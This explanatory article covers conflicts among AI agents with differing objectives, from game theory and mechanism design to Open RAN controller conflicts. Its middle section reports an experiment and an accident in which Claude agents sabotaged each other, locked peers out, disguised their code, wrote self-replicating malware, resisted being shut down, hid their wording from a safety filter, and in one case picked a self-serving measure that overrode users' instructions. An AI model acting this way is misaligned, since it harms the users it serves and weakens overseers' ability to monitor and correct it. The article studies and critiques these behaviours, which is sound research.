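# Conflicts among AI agents with different objectives, and how they grow with the number of agent types

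## What a conflict of objectives is, and why no single rule resolves them all

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. When several agents act on the same system, their goals can conflict. For example, one agent may try to save electricity while another tries to keep a service fast, and both control the same machine. The result can be poor even when both agents work correctly. Such conflicts occur in mobile networks, power grids, road traffic, advertising auctions and online marketplaces, and lately among language-model agents that work together on one task. Most of the theory predates these agents and comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from the part of economics that designs auctions, votes and other rules for reaching a joint decision.

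An agent's objective is whatever it acts to bring about, whether the objective comes from its training, its instructions or the person it serves. Agents with the same objective and the same design are interchangeable and belong to one agent type. A group with more than one type is a mixed population. The number of agents and the number of types are easy to confuse, but they can have quite different effects, even in a very small group.

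### Two agents and one room

Two tenants share an open-plan office. One likes it at 24 degrees and has an agent that runs the heating. The other likes it at 20 and has an agent that runs the cooling. With both systems off, the room stays at 22, and each agent can push the temperature up to three degrees in its own direction. Suppose each agent starts with 10 points, loses 2 for every degree between the room's temperature and its tenant's ideal, and loses 1 for every degree it pushes, to represent the electricity it uses.

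| | Room | Heating agent | Cooling agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems off | 22° | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Heating pushes 2 degrees, cooling off | 24° | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Both push 3 degrees | 22° | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The last column shows total welfare, which is the sum of what all the agents, or the people they serve, get from an outcome on a stated common scale. It is highest with both systems off, but the agents will not stay there. An agent loses 1 point and gains 2 for each degree it pushes, so it keeps pushing until the room reaches the agent's target or its system reaches its limit. Both systems end up at full power, with the room still at 22. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. An agent that eased off by one degree would save 1 point but lose 2.

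The tenants in that office disagree about the temperature, so a gain for one agent is a loss for the other. This is a conflict of objectives, and it would remain even if the agents were perfectly sensible. The agents are also miscoordinated, because they are using electricity to cancel each other out although a result better for both was available. An agreement to switch both systems off would end the miscoordination but not the conflict.

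The price of anarchy measures how far the worst equilibrium falls short of the best outcome. In the office, the worst equilibrium has a welfare of 6 and the best outcome has 12, so the ratio is 1/2. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) defines the measure for costs, as the worst equilibrium's cost divided by the lowest possible cost. In the paper's smallest case, two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and the cost is the load on the busier link. If each agent picks a link by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing its odds, yet half the time both pick the same link. The busier link therefore carries 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 in the best arrangement, so the price of anarchy is 3/2.

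This measure depends on the scale used to score welfare. If each office agent started with 20 points instead of 10, both would behave the same way, but the totals would be 26 and 32, and the agents would appear to keep 81 percent of the best welfare. Percentages from different systems can therefore be compared only if the systems use comparable scales. Roughgarden (2015) also points out in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that such bounds are meaningful only if the players reach an equilibrium, which learning agents may never do.

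If a second heating agent, identical to the first, is added, the office has three agents but still two types. The two heaters overpower the cooler and hold the room at 24, and the cooling agent drops from 3 points to −1. The gap between the equilibrium and the best possible total is still 6 points. Suppose instead that the new agent is of a third type, which controls neither system and wants a low electricity bill. It gets 6 points, less 1 for every degree of push by the other two. The gap doubles to 12, because the wasted electricity now lowers the new agent's score too. These figures depend on the scores chosen, but they show that one extra agent can change who wins or raise the total loss, depending on whether it brings a new objective.

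Loss can also grow when all the agents are of one type. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links, the price of anarchy is 3/2 for any number of agents. But with *m* interchangeable agents and *m* identical links, it rises without limit as *m* grows, at least as fast as log *m* / log log *m*. Agents of the same type can be rivals because each is trying to get its own traffic through.

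Types may also differ in design but share an objective. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without the special training. Both had the objective of clearing a path, so these failures were miscoordination rather than a conflict of objectives. The test was small and the models are now old, but the mechanism does not depend on weak models, because two sound conventions can be incompatible.

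### Why the objectives do not add up by themselves

A coordinator, a single program that receives both agents' requests and picks the outcome with the largest total score, could settle the conflict in the office, but someone would have to decide how much each agent's points count. Multiplying the cooling agent's whole score by three doesn't change its behaviour, because the same choices still earn it the most points. But it does change the coordinator's choice, from 22 degrees with both systems off to 20 degrees with the cooling on. We can't tell which scale is right from either agent's objective or from watching the agents.

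Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow thought comparisons of utility between people were meaningless, so he tried to work from rankings alone. He found that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and preventing any one person's preferences from always deciding the result.

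Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, see such comparisons as the most promising escape from these negative results. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that the claim that social choice needs comparisons of welfare is false if read narrowly, but that a broader version of it survives. For AI agents, the practical position seems clearer than the philosophical one. If one company owns both agents, it can set the weights on their objectives, but this is a business decision that can't be settled by analyzing the agents. If the agents have different owners, the owners are arguing about the weights themselves.

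Agents can share a main goal and still have conflicting objectives. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) imagine agents that deliver medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a humanitarian organisation, two governments and a logistics company. All four want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian agent puts need first, each government prefers its own citizens, and the company looks after its costs and contracts. Carichon and colleagues suggest looking for outcomes on the Pareto frontier, where no agent can gain unless another loses. This is a sound first step because it rules out waste, such as running both systems at once in the office. But it still leaves every temperature from 20 to 24, and choosing among them requires a weighting.

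### Agents that gain by misreporting

Even if the owners agree on a rule, the coordinator still has to learn the agents' objectives, and usually it can only ask. Suppose three agents have ideal temperatures of 20, 22 and 24, and the coordinator sets the room to the average of their requests. Honest requests give 22, but the agent that prefers 24 can raise the average to exactly 24 by asking for 30.

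Better rules than averaging can also reward agents for misreporting what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite reached independently and published in 1975, covers rules that take each agent's ranking of the options and return one winner without using chance. If agents may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, then either the rule has a dictator, an agent whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or an agent can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking. Gibbard derived this from a wider theorem about procedures of any form, including ones with no ballots. Without chance, only a trivial procedure guarantees every participant a move that is best whatever the others do.

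The theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate exist, but not how often they arise or how easily an agent would spot one. A profitable lie often depends on knowing roughly what the others will report. Manipulation can also be avoided when the theorem's conditions don't hold. With only two options, a majority vote gives no agent a reason to lie. With more options, a safe rule can exist if the agents' preferences are more restricted than the theorem assumes. If each agent has an ideal temperature and likes the room less the further it drifts from that ideal, the coordinator can take the median request instead of the average. With requests of 20, 22 and 24, the median is 22, and it stays at 22 if the third agent asks for 30. Asking for less than 22 would only move the room further from the 24 that agent wants.

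The median helps less when the agents set temperature and ventilation together and care about how the two combine. For a broad class of such preferences, dictatorships are again the only rules that respect unanimous wishes and give no agent a reason to misreport. Using a lottery helps little, because any lottery that gives no agent a reason to misreport and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another is equivalent to picking a dictator at random.

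### What payments can do

Payments offer a more general solution. If agents can value each option in money, their possible preferences are partly restricted, since every agent prefers to pay less. The best-known rule of this kind is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule. Each agent reports a value for every option, and the coordinator picks the option with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays what its presence costs the others, which is the highest total value they could have had without it minus the total they get from the chosen option.

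Agent A values option X at 10, while agents B and C value option Y at 7 and 5, so Y wins by 12 to 10. Each agent pays the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total value. Without B, X would have won and the other two agents would have had 10 instead of C's 5, so B pays 5. Without C, X would also have won and the other two would have had 10 instead of B's 7, so C pays 3. A doesn't change the outcome, so it pays nothing. After paying, B and C each gain 2.

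B has no reason to lie. If it reports 100, Y still wins and B still pays 5. If it reports 4, the total for Y falls to 9, X wins, and B loses its gain of 2. Ausubel and Milgrom prove the general case in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. An agent's net gain is its own value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported value for that option, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. The agent cannot change that last amount. If it reports honestly, the coordinator maximises the sum of the other two, and so chooses the option that gives the agent the largest net gain.

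The rule handles the weighting problem by measuring every agent's values in money. This is convenient, but an agent with a wealthy owner can then report larger values and count for more.

In a two-sided trade, the rule also collects less money than it pays out. When one agent sells an item to another, the buyer pays what the item is worth to the seller, since that is what the seller gives up, and the seller receives what it is worth to the buyer. If the item is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, an outsider has to put in the missing 0.2.

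Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that no cleverer rule avoids this. In their setting one seller has one indivisible item and there is one buyer. Each side knows its own value and treats the other's as an independent random draw. Each value can fall anywhere in some range, with positive probability density throughout, and the two ranges overlap. Both sides are risk-neutral and count money and the item separately. Under those conditions no rule can do all of the following:

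- make honesty each side's best policy when the other side is honest;
- leave neither side expecting a loss from taking part;
- run without outside money;
- complete the sale whenever the buyer's value is higher, and only then.

Honesty is less of a restriction than it seems, because any equilibrium of any haggling procedure has an honest equivalent with the same outcomes.

Myerson and Satterthwaite work out the case in which the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Completing every worthwhile deal would require a subsidy of 1/6, equal to the entire expected gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best possible rule completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The two sides can achieve this by each naming a price and trading at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value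 of 0.5 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they miss a worthwhile deal. Buyers and sellers miss 7 in every 16 worthwhile deals this way, but those deals have the smallest gains, so about 84 percent of the possible gain remains.

Whether trade can be efficient also depends on the conditions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with even odds, a fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that efficient trade also becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. Having more traders helps too. An earlier text of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists results, from 1985 onwards, in which trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and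 sellers grow. But economists found that for a good everyone shares, inefficiency grows as more agents join. A room temperature or a network setting is closer to a shared good than to a traded one.

Another weakness of the VCG rule is that it guarantees honesty only when agents act separately. Suppose B and C agree to report 100 each. Y still wins, but it would now win on either report alone, so neither B nor C changes the outcome and neither pays anything. Here the agreement only eliminates the payments, because Y was the right choice anyway. If B and C valued Y at just 3 and 2, the same reports would still get them Y for free, and total welfare would drop from 10 to 5.

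Ausubel and Milgrom give the equivalent for a VCG auction of two radio licences. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and has no use for a single licence. Two others each value one licence at $0.5 billion and should lose. But if both of them bid $2 billion, each wins a licence at a price of zero. A single bidder can do the same by registering under two names, which is a problem when bidders are software, because a second copy costs almost nothing. These problems disappear if all bidders treat the items as substitutes. If they don't, there is little room to fix the rule. Under mild technical conditions, VCG is the only rule based on reported values that makes honesty the best policy whatever others report, always picks the efficient outcome, and neither charges nor pays the losers.

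### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

B and C cooperated very well with each other but failed A and the coordinator. Hammond and colleagues include failures like this in their report, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. They classify multi-agent failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it, and conflict occurs when agents with different objectives fail to cooperate. Collusion is unwelcome cooperation, as between firms that should be competing on price. In Germany, for example, fuel stations widely adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and investigators found that margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors.

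Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination more narrowly, and conflict more broadly, than many other writers do. Miscoordination requires agents to have the same objective, meaning that they rank all outcomes identically. Two teammates who win or lose together meet this condition, but two agents that each want to win the same prize do not. Conflict is any outcome off the Pareto frontier when interests partly overlap. The heater and the cooler running at full power would therefore count as conflict rather than miscoordination, because their tenants want different things. An office stuck at 24 degrees with the cooling off would not count as conflict, no matter how unhappy the second tenant was, because nobody could gain without someone else losing.

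*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, uses the same three headings. But the terms are not yet standard. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses "miscoordination" for agents that work at cross-purposes, which Hammond and colleagues would mostly call "conflict".

Their examples of conflict include military escalation and extortion, but also everyday social dilemmas, in which each agent's incentives conflict with the common good. An AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant would be a nuisance, but a city full of them would make reservations useless, even if they were all copies of the same product. They also cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of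 the fifteen models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases.

Those are old models, and newer ones may manage a lake better. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. But they think more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the desired outcome. Aligning each agent more closely with the person it serves does not help when those people disagree.

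## Three coding agents told to rewrite one program in three languages

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* how coding agents behaved when given incompatible instructions. Each run used three copies of one of the company's Claude models, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held an application's backend (the part that runs on a server), written in Python. The researchers told each agent to rewrite the backend in a different language. The languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers tested each model in 120 runs.

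The agents were competing to replace one live server, so at most one of them could fully carry out its instruction, although all three versions of the code could exist on the same disk.

### From discovery to sabotage

An agent in this position learns about the others from what happens to its own work. It installs its version of the server and later finds a different one running. Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's, which gave them all better reason to be suspicious.

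The interference then became more aggressive. Agents cut off each other's access to the server, shut down each other's programs automatically and disguised their own code, sometimes as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of what they wrote as self-replicating malware.

The agents were right that somebody kept undoing their work but wrong about why, and the sensible response depends on the reason. Agents have to keep an intruder out, but they can ask a colleague about a conflicting order, or ask whoever gave it. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher interviewed by TechRadar, thinks two agents could cause a security incident just because neither understands the other's intent or authority.

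Recognising the others as colleagues did not always stop an agent from using force. In one run, a copy of Claude Mythos Preview considered removing the other agents' access and called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues" in its reasoning. It then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable. An agent may think locking out a colleague is responsible if it sees no other way to stop the damage.

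### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four endings. The last column of this table is an inference from the definitions.

| Ending | What happened | What the three users were left with |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | One user could get the language they asked for |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue | One user could get the language they asked for |
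| Truce | All three agents agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way | One user or none, depending on the terms |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going after four hours | Probably no stable server in any of the languages |

Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, with dozens left unresolved for each model. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model when it came out in June 2026, reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98 percent).

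Many truces began when an agent worked out that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. The agents explained the conflict and apologised in notes they left in the shared code, removed their malicious programs, and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

Anthropic classified runs by their final state, so the 98 percent includes some runs in which a Mythos 5 agent first won by locking the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 similarly reports that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that being better at carrying out tasks does not make a model better at coordinating, and that a more capable model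 can resort to force sooner.

Anthropic attributes the older models' record to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. That is plausible, since a truce depends on agents guessing that the others have orders too. The four-hour limit may also have disadvantaged slower models, some of which might have reached an agreement with more time.

### The speed contest

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict by comparing how well the application performed in each language and agreeing that the winner would take over the codebase. In the run that Anthropic describes most fully, the Rust agent drew up the proposal, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded after losing.

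The Rust agent had good reason to want that measure, since Rust programs often run faster than equivalents in Go or TypeScript. This is partly because Rust has no garbage collector, a background process that finds and frees unused memory. In its reasoning, the agent predicted that Rust would probably win and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means choosing a measure for the result it will give.

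The Rust agent gained by choosing speed as the measure. If the measure had been how easily the users' own staff could maintain the code, another language might have won. The agent didn't need to cheat on the speed test, which would have been hard because any of the agents could run it again. In a vote or an auction, by contrast, an agent can gain by misreporting what it wants.

Suppose each user values getting the language they asked for at 9 points and gets nothing from the other two. Total welfare is then 9 whichever language wins. If the agents draw lots, each user can expect 3 points. If they race, and Rust has a 90 percent chance of winning while the others have 5 percent each, the Rust user can expect 8.1 points and the others 0.45 each. The race is much worse than the draw for those two users, although it looks just as neutral. The race can also reduce total welfare. If the user who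 asked for Go valued it at 20 points, a Rust victory would produce 9 points instead of the 20 available, and a speed test would not show this because it doesn't measure how much users value each language.

The users had asked for particular languages, and the agents' instructions didn't make that choice depend on speed. A company might want its server in TypeScript because its programmers know TypeScript, and a faster server in Rust would be no use to it. Anthropic calls the contest a "self-negotiated commitment device", meaning that the agents bound themselves in advance to accept the result. The losing agents abandoned their users' instructions to keep that promise.

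*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, mainly complains that the truce worked but the delegation failed. Economists would call the users principals, people who delegate a task to someone else. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the term "agency loss" for what principals suffer when an agent's goals diverge from theirs. That paper mostly concerns agents that hide or distort information, but the Go and TypeScript agents could have caused such a loss without hiding anything from their users, because they gave up something they had no right to give up.

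### Whether a truce is a success

At least two of the three users were going to be disappointed whatever the agents did, so a concession was not a failure in itself. It matters more who decided which users would lose out. An agent that concedes after a contest has already made that choice for the users. If it stops and reports the conflict instead, its user loses some time, but the decision is left to people who can say how much each language matters to them.

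Anthropic's category of truces includes both. Many of the truces involved a request for human help, but Anthropic does not say how many, or how many came from contests, so the 98 percent can't be used as a success rate. Counting satisfied users would not measure success well either. A lockout or a speed contest can satisfy one user, and a stand-down satisfies nobody until a human replies, but most employers would probably prefer the stand-down.

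Training agents to give way sooner might prevent some turf wars but make collusion easier. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) wants agents to stay focused on their assigned goal and not adopt a group's, but without pursuing it so eagerly that they take extreme action or resist correction. The saboteurs were too eager, and the agents that conceded were arguably too quick to adopt the group's decision. Anderson thinks it is now important to know how readily agents will drop their own task for one a group gives them, because strong deference makes large-scale collusion more likely.

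Anthropic sees a similar difficulty in wanting agents to make important decisions without supervision and also to recognise when they should stop and ask. In this test, recognising when to ask mattered more, because an agent could not have worked out which language the users should end up with, however skilled it was at rewriting servers.

### One model with three objectives

All three agents in a run had the same design and differed only in their target languages. They were still three agent types because they had different objectives. In the ambulance test by Hammond and colleagues, by contrast, the agents had the same objective but different training. Anthropic's result shows that agents can sabotage each other even when they have the same design and the same maker.

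It is unclear how much of the fighting came from the different objectives. Three copies told to move the server to the same language, and again unaware of each other, might also have overwritten each other's work and suspected sabotage, but Anthropic reports no such comparison runs.

An accident at Anthropic suggests that they could have. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5 before release, Anthropic found that a fault had sometimes started several agents in the same working directory. The agents were supposed to solve maths problems independently, but they shared files and a limit on how many requests they could make. Although nobody had given them contradictory orders, many of them shut down the agents they shared with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, sometimes using disguises and decoys. Some also misread the cause, though differently from the agents in the August test.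 They thought an automatic safety filter was reacting to certain words in their reasoning, so they began to disguise their vocabulary.

Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployment inspired the August test, but does not say whether it meant this accident. The accident shows that agents can fight over a shared resource even when their tasks are compatible. Contradictory orders make such a fight harder to end. The maths agents only needed separate directories, but separating the coding agents would not have been enough, because someone had to choose a language.

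Using identical copies may also have affected how the runs ended. Anthropic notes that copies of one model tend to act alike in similar situations, so if one makes a bad decision, the others are likely to repeat it. This could explain why all three agents so readily suspected sabotage. It could also have helped the Mythos 5 agents reach a truce, because when one proposed it, the other two shared its inclination to accept. A truce between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6, or between Claude and another company's model, might be harder to reach, but the test included no runs with mixed models. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior than these did.

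Every run had three agents with three objectives, so the results cannot show whether a fourth language, or a second agent working on Rust, would have made the conflict worse. A large number of agents does not necessarily lead to a turf war. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents running a newer Claude model that together reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Those agents had one goal, a shared database, and several layers of safety controls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared goal. Agents built on one model can also fail in other ways. In Anthropic's other August tests, software teams with a common goal struggled to combine their work, agents flooded a job queue, and sellers fixed prices.

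### Incompatible orders and wide permissions

The researchers built the conflict into the instructions. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act on them. But the instructions did not determine how the conflict ended. The same three instructions led mostly to lockouts and stalemates with the older models and almost always to truces with Mythos 5. A human contractor who found someone else's work on the server would probably have asked about it before attacking it.

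The objection is stronger against estimates of how often this happens. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that the researchers gave the agents both contradictory tasks and full administrative control of the server, a combination it considers rare in normal use. It treats the experiment as a stress test, which can show how a conflict unfolds but not how common such conflicts are. Anthropic's monitoring supports this reading. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the model outputs it checked showed agents shutting down each other's programs, and all of those cases came from the maths accident.

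That figure may reflect how rarely agents shared a workspace in early 2026 more than how they behave when they do. Anderson describes the three coding goals as only slightly different, and expects that as training makes agents more eager, smaller mistakes could set off surprising conflicts even in settings meant to be cooperative. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that less artificial tasks can also go badly when agents for different users share everyday resources such as a budget or a group food order.

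The agents' wide permissions affected the results. Fowler recommends giving agents only the permissions they need for a specific task and requiring human approval for sensitive actions. Without administrative control, an agent could not have locked the others out, so the runs that ended by force would have ended differently. But each agent still needed permission to replace the server, since that was its job. Three agents with only that permission could have kept replacing each other's versions for the full four hours.

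A more complete remedy is to settle the language before any agent starts. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that a central program could have done this if it had real authority and not just a job title. It would need to enforce rules that the agents could not rewrite, including when to stop and who checks that the finished work is what the user wanted. This is practical when one organisation employs all three users. Otherwise, the program can stop the agents from fighting, but the users still have to agree on a language.

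## Control programs from different vendors in one mobile network

One company, the operator, runs all the programs that tune a mobile network, so it has the authority to decide which goals matter most. But the programs may come from several vendors, and the operator usually can't see how they work inside. It may not know that two of them conflict until calls start dropping, and even then it may not know which two.

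The radio access network, or RAN, is the part of a mobile network that links phones to base stations. Open RAN is a design that uses standard interfaces so that equipment and software from different companies work together. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of operators, vendors and researchers, writes the specifications. Open RAN controllers can run third-party programs, mainly xApps and rApps. xApps act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, for example to share out radio capacity. rApps work on longer timescales and often set policies for xApps to follow. Many of these programs use machine learning. One may be designed to speed up downloads, another to save energy and another to reduce dropped calls, so they are different agent types even on the same controller.

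Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, trace the problem to the self-organising networks of 4G. One function moved phones out of crowded cells, while another was meant to stop phones from switching cells too early. Both controlled the same setting, which helps determine when a phone moves to a neighbouring cell. If one function lowered it, the other raised it again, and each kept repeating its request because the improvement it was meant to produce never came. A single vendor usually wrote all the functions, so it could restrict one to values that suited the other. Open RAN removes that safeguard because the programs can come from different vendors. According to Wadud and colleagues, more than 50 vendors are now developing xApps and rApps, and some controllers have room for hundreds of xApps.

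### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance classifies conflicts by how one program's actions reach another:

- In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter to incompatible values. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) give an example in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*: one program raises a base station's transmission power to reach phones at the edge of its cell, while another lowers it to reduce interference.
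- In an indirect conflict, the programs set different parameters that have a known effect on the same result. One program might tilt an antenna while another changes the setting that triggers a switch between cells. Both move the boundary of the cell.
- In an implicit conflict, nobody knows about the link until something goes wrong. An energy-saving program might switch off one of a cell's frequency carriers. The cell becomes congested, and a program responsible for service quality sees speeds fall without any sign of the cause.

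Indirect and implicit conflicts differ in whether engineers know of the link, so an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one when somebody discovers the link.

None of these definitions involves objectives. Some researchers say two programs are in direct conflict whenever they control the same parameter, even if they would always choose the same value. Programs with opposed objectives may also run together for hours without interfering with each other. When few people are using their phones, a program that maximises speed needs little capacity, so it doesn't hinder a program that saves energy. An Open RAN "conflict" is therefore often only a possible conflict of objectives.

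### A throughput program and an energy-saving program

In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran conflicting control programs together on Colosseum, an emulator with real radio hardware. They recreated one base station in Rome with six devices. The programs divided its 50 blocks of spectrum among broadband, urgent short messages and sensor traffic. Running alone, a throughput program gave broadband users a median of about 4 megabits per second, while an energy-saving program running alone held broadband to about 5 blocks. When both ran, the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput fell to about half the throughput program's result alone, and the network used more blocks than under the energy-saving program alone.

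Each program did worse on its own objective than it had alone, but not all of that loss was waste, because an operator that cares about both speed and energy would accept a somewhat slower network. A steady allocation between the two extremes would be a better benchmark, since comparing against it would show how much of the loss came from the swings.

The programs were also very simple. They came from a set of five stand-ins, each drawing a new allocation at random every 250 milliseconds around its own fixed average. They didn't learn or react to each other. The experiment shows what happens when two programs keep overwriting each other's settings, but not whether more capable agents would escalate the conflict or resolve it.

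The five programs, here called A to E, are ordered by how far their broadband allocations were from A's. Brach del Prever and colleagues describe programs as having similar goals when their average allocations are similar, as A's and B's were. Broadband throughput was still 16.4 percent lower with A and B running together than with A alone, while the allocation fell by only 8.6 percent. With A and E, the allocation fell by about 26 percent and throughput by 31.8 percent. A and E appear to be the same pair that halved throughput in the opening experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why the drop was smaller here. In another run, A stayed on while the other programs joined it one at a time for two minutes each. The swings were larger when the added program's allocations were further from A's.

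With A and B together, urgent messages gained some of what broadband lost. They got 51 percent more blocks, and the queue of waiting data shrank by 84 percent. Whether the network as a whole was worse off depends on how much the operator values each service.

### Measuring severity before deployment

PACIFISTA is a system for finding such conflicts before the programs go live. It runs each program alone in a test network, records its settings and the resulting performance, and builds separate profiles for different traffic, locations and signal conditions. Brach del Prever and colleagues collected at least 3,000 samples per program for each service.

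The system then compares the profiles of two programs. For each program, it plots a rising curve showing how often the program allocated a given number of blocks or fewer. One measure of conflict is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. This measure detects differences well but is poor at showing how large they are. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.98 between A and C and 1.00 between A and E. Another measure uses the area between the curves and gives 0.49 for A and C and 0.81 for A and E.

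A large difference in settings may have little effect on users, so the severity score compares performance instead. The simplest version calculates the area measure for throughput and for data queue length, then averages the two. For A and B these are 0.13 and 0.29, so the severity is 0.21. For A and E it is 0.59. The operator can give more weight to the performance measures it considers most important.

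Finally, the operator sets a limit on how much conflict to tolerate and ranks the programs by priority. PACIFISTA considers them in that order and admits each one only if its severity score against every program already admitted is within the limit. A can run only alongside B at a limit of 0.25, but A, B, C and D can all run together at 0.5.

The study also compared three programs trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good results. All three had the same objective, but one controlled how capacity was divided among services, another the order in which users were served, and the third both. The throughput profile of the program that controlled both differed from those of the other two by 0.13 and 0.27, compared with a difference of 0.41 between A and E. This suggests that differences in design matter less than differences in objective, although these figures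 come from comparing profiles rather than from running the three programs together.

A severity score measures how differently two programs behave, but not how the network will perform when both are running. In *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict network performance from the two programs' separate profiles. When two programs control the same parameter, each request stands until the next one arrives. The result should therefore be roughly a mixture of the two profiles, weighted by how often each program acts. If an energy-saving program acts every 2 seconds and a throughput program every 10, the energy-saving profile gets a weight of 5/6.

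In three tests with different timings, the predicted and measured throughput profiles differed by at most 0.03 on the area measure. Predictions of the allocation were less accurate, off by up to 0.12. The largest error arose partly because the energy-saving program ensured users had enough capacity, so it rarely cut as deeply as its profile suggested. The method assumes that neither program changes its behaviour much in response to the other. Learning agents may well break that assumption, and in theory their responses to each other may never settle.

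The formula also implies that a program gains influence by acting more often, regardless of how important it is to the operator. If two copies of an energy-saving program and one throughput program each acted once a second, at evenly spaced times, energy saving would control the setting two-thirds of the time, instead of half the time with a single copy. The extra copy changes which objective prevails, as the second heating agent did in the shared office.

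Opposed objectives did surprisingly little damage in these tests. The two programs' allocations differed by 0.59, but their throughput differed by only 0.23, and the overall severity was 0.20. This was slightly lower than the 0.21 for A and B, the pair with similar goals in the 2024 study. The 2026 tests had fewer devices and lighter broadband traffic, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they show that an operator can't judge the harm from the programs' stated goals alone.

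### How possible conflicts multiply

With *n* different programs, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict. Some conflicts may arise only among three or more programs, and there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible groups of two or more. The table also counts the cases in which two programs compete to set the same parameter, assuming that every program can set the same five parameters.

| Programs | Pairs | Pairs contesting one of 5 parameters | Groups of two or more |
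|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 26 |
| 20 | 190 | 950 | 1,048,555 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 6,125 | About 1.1 quadrillion |

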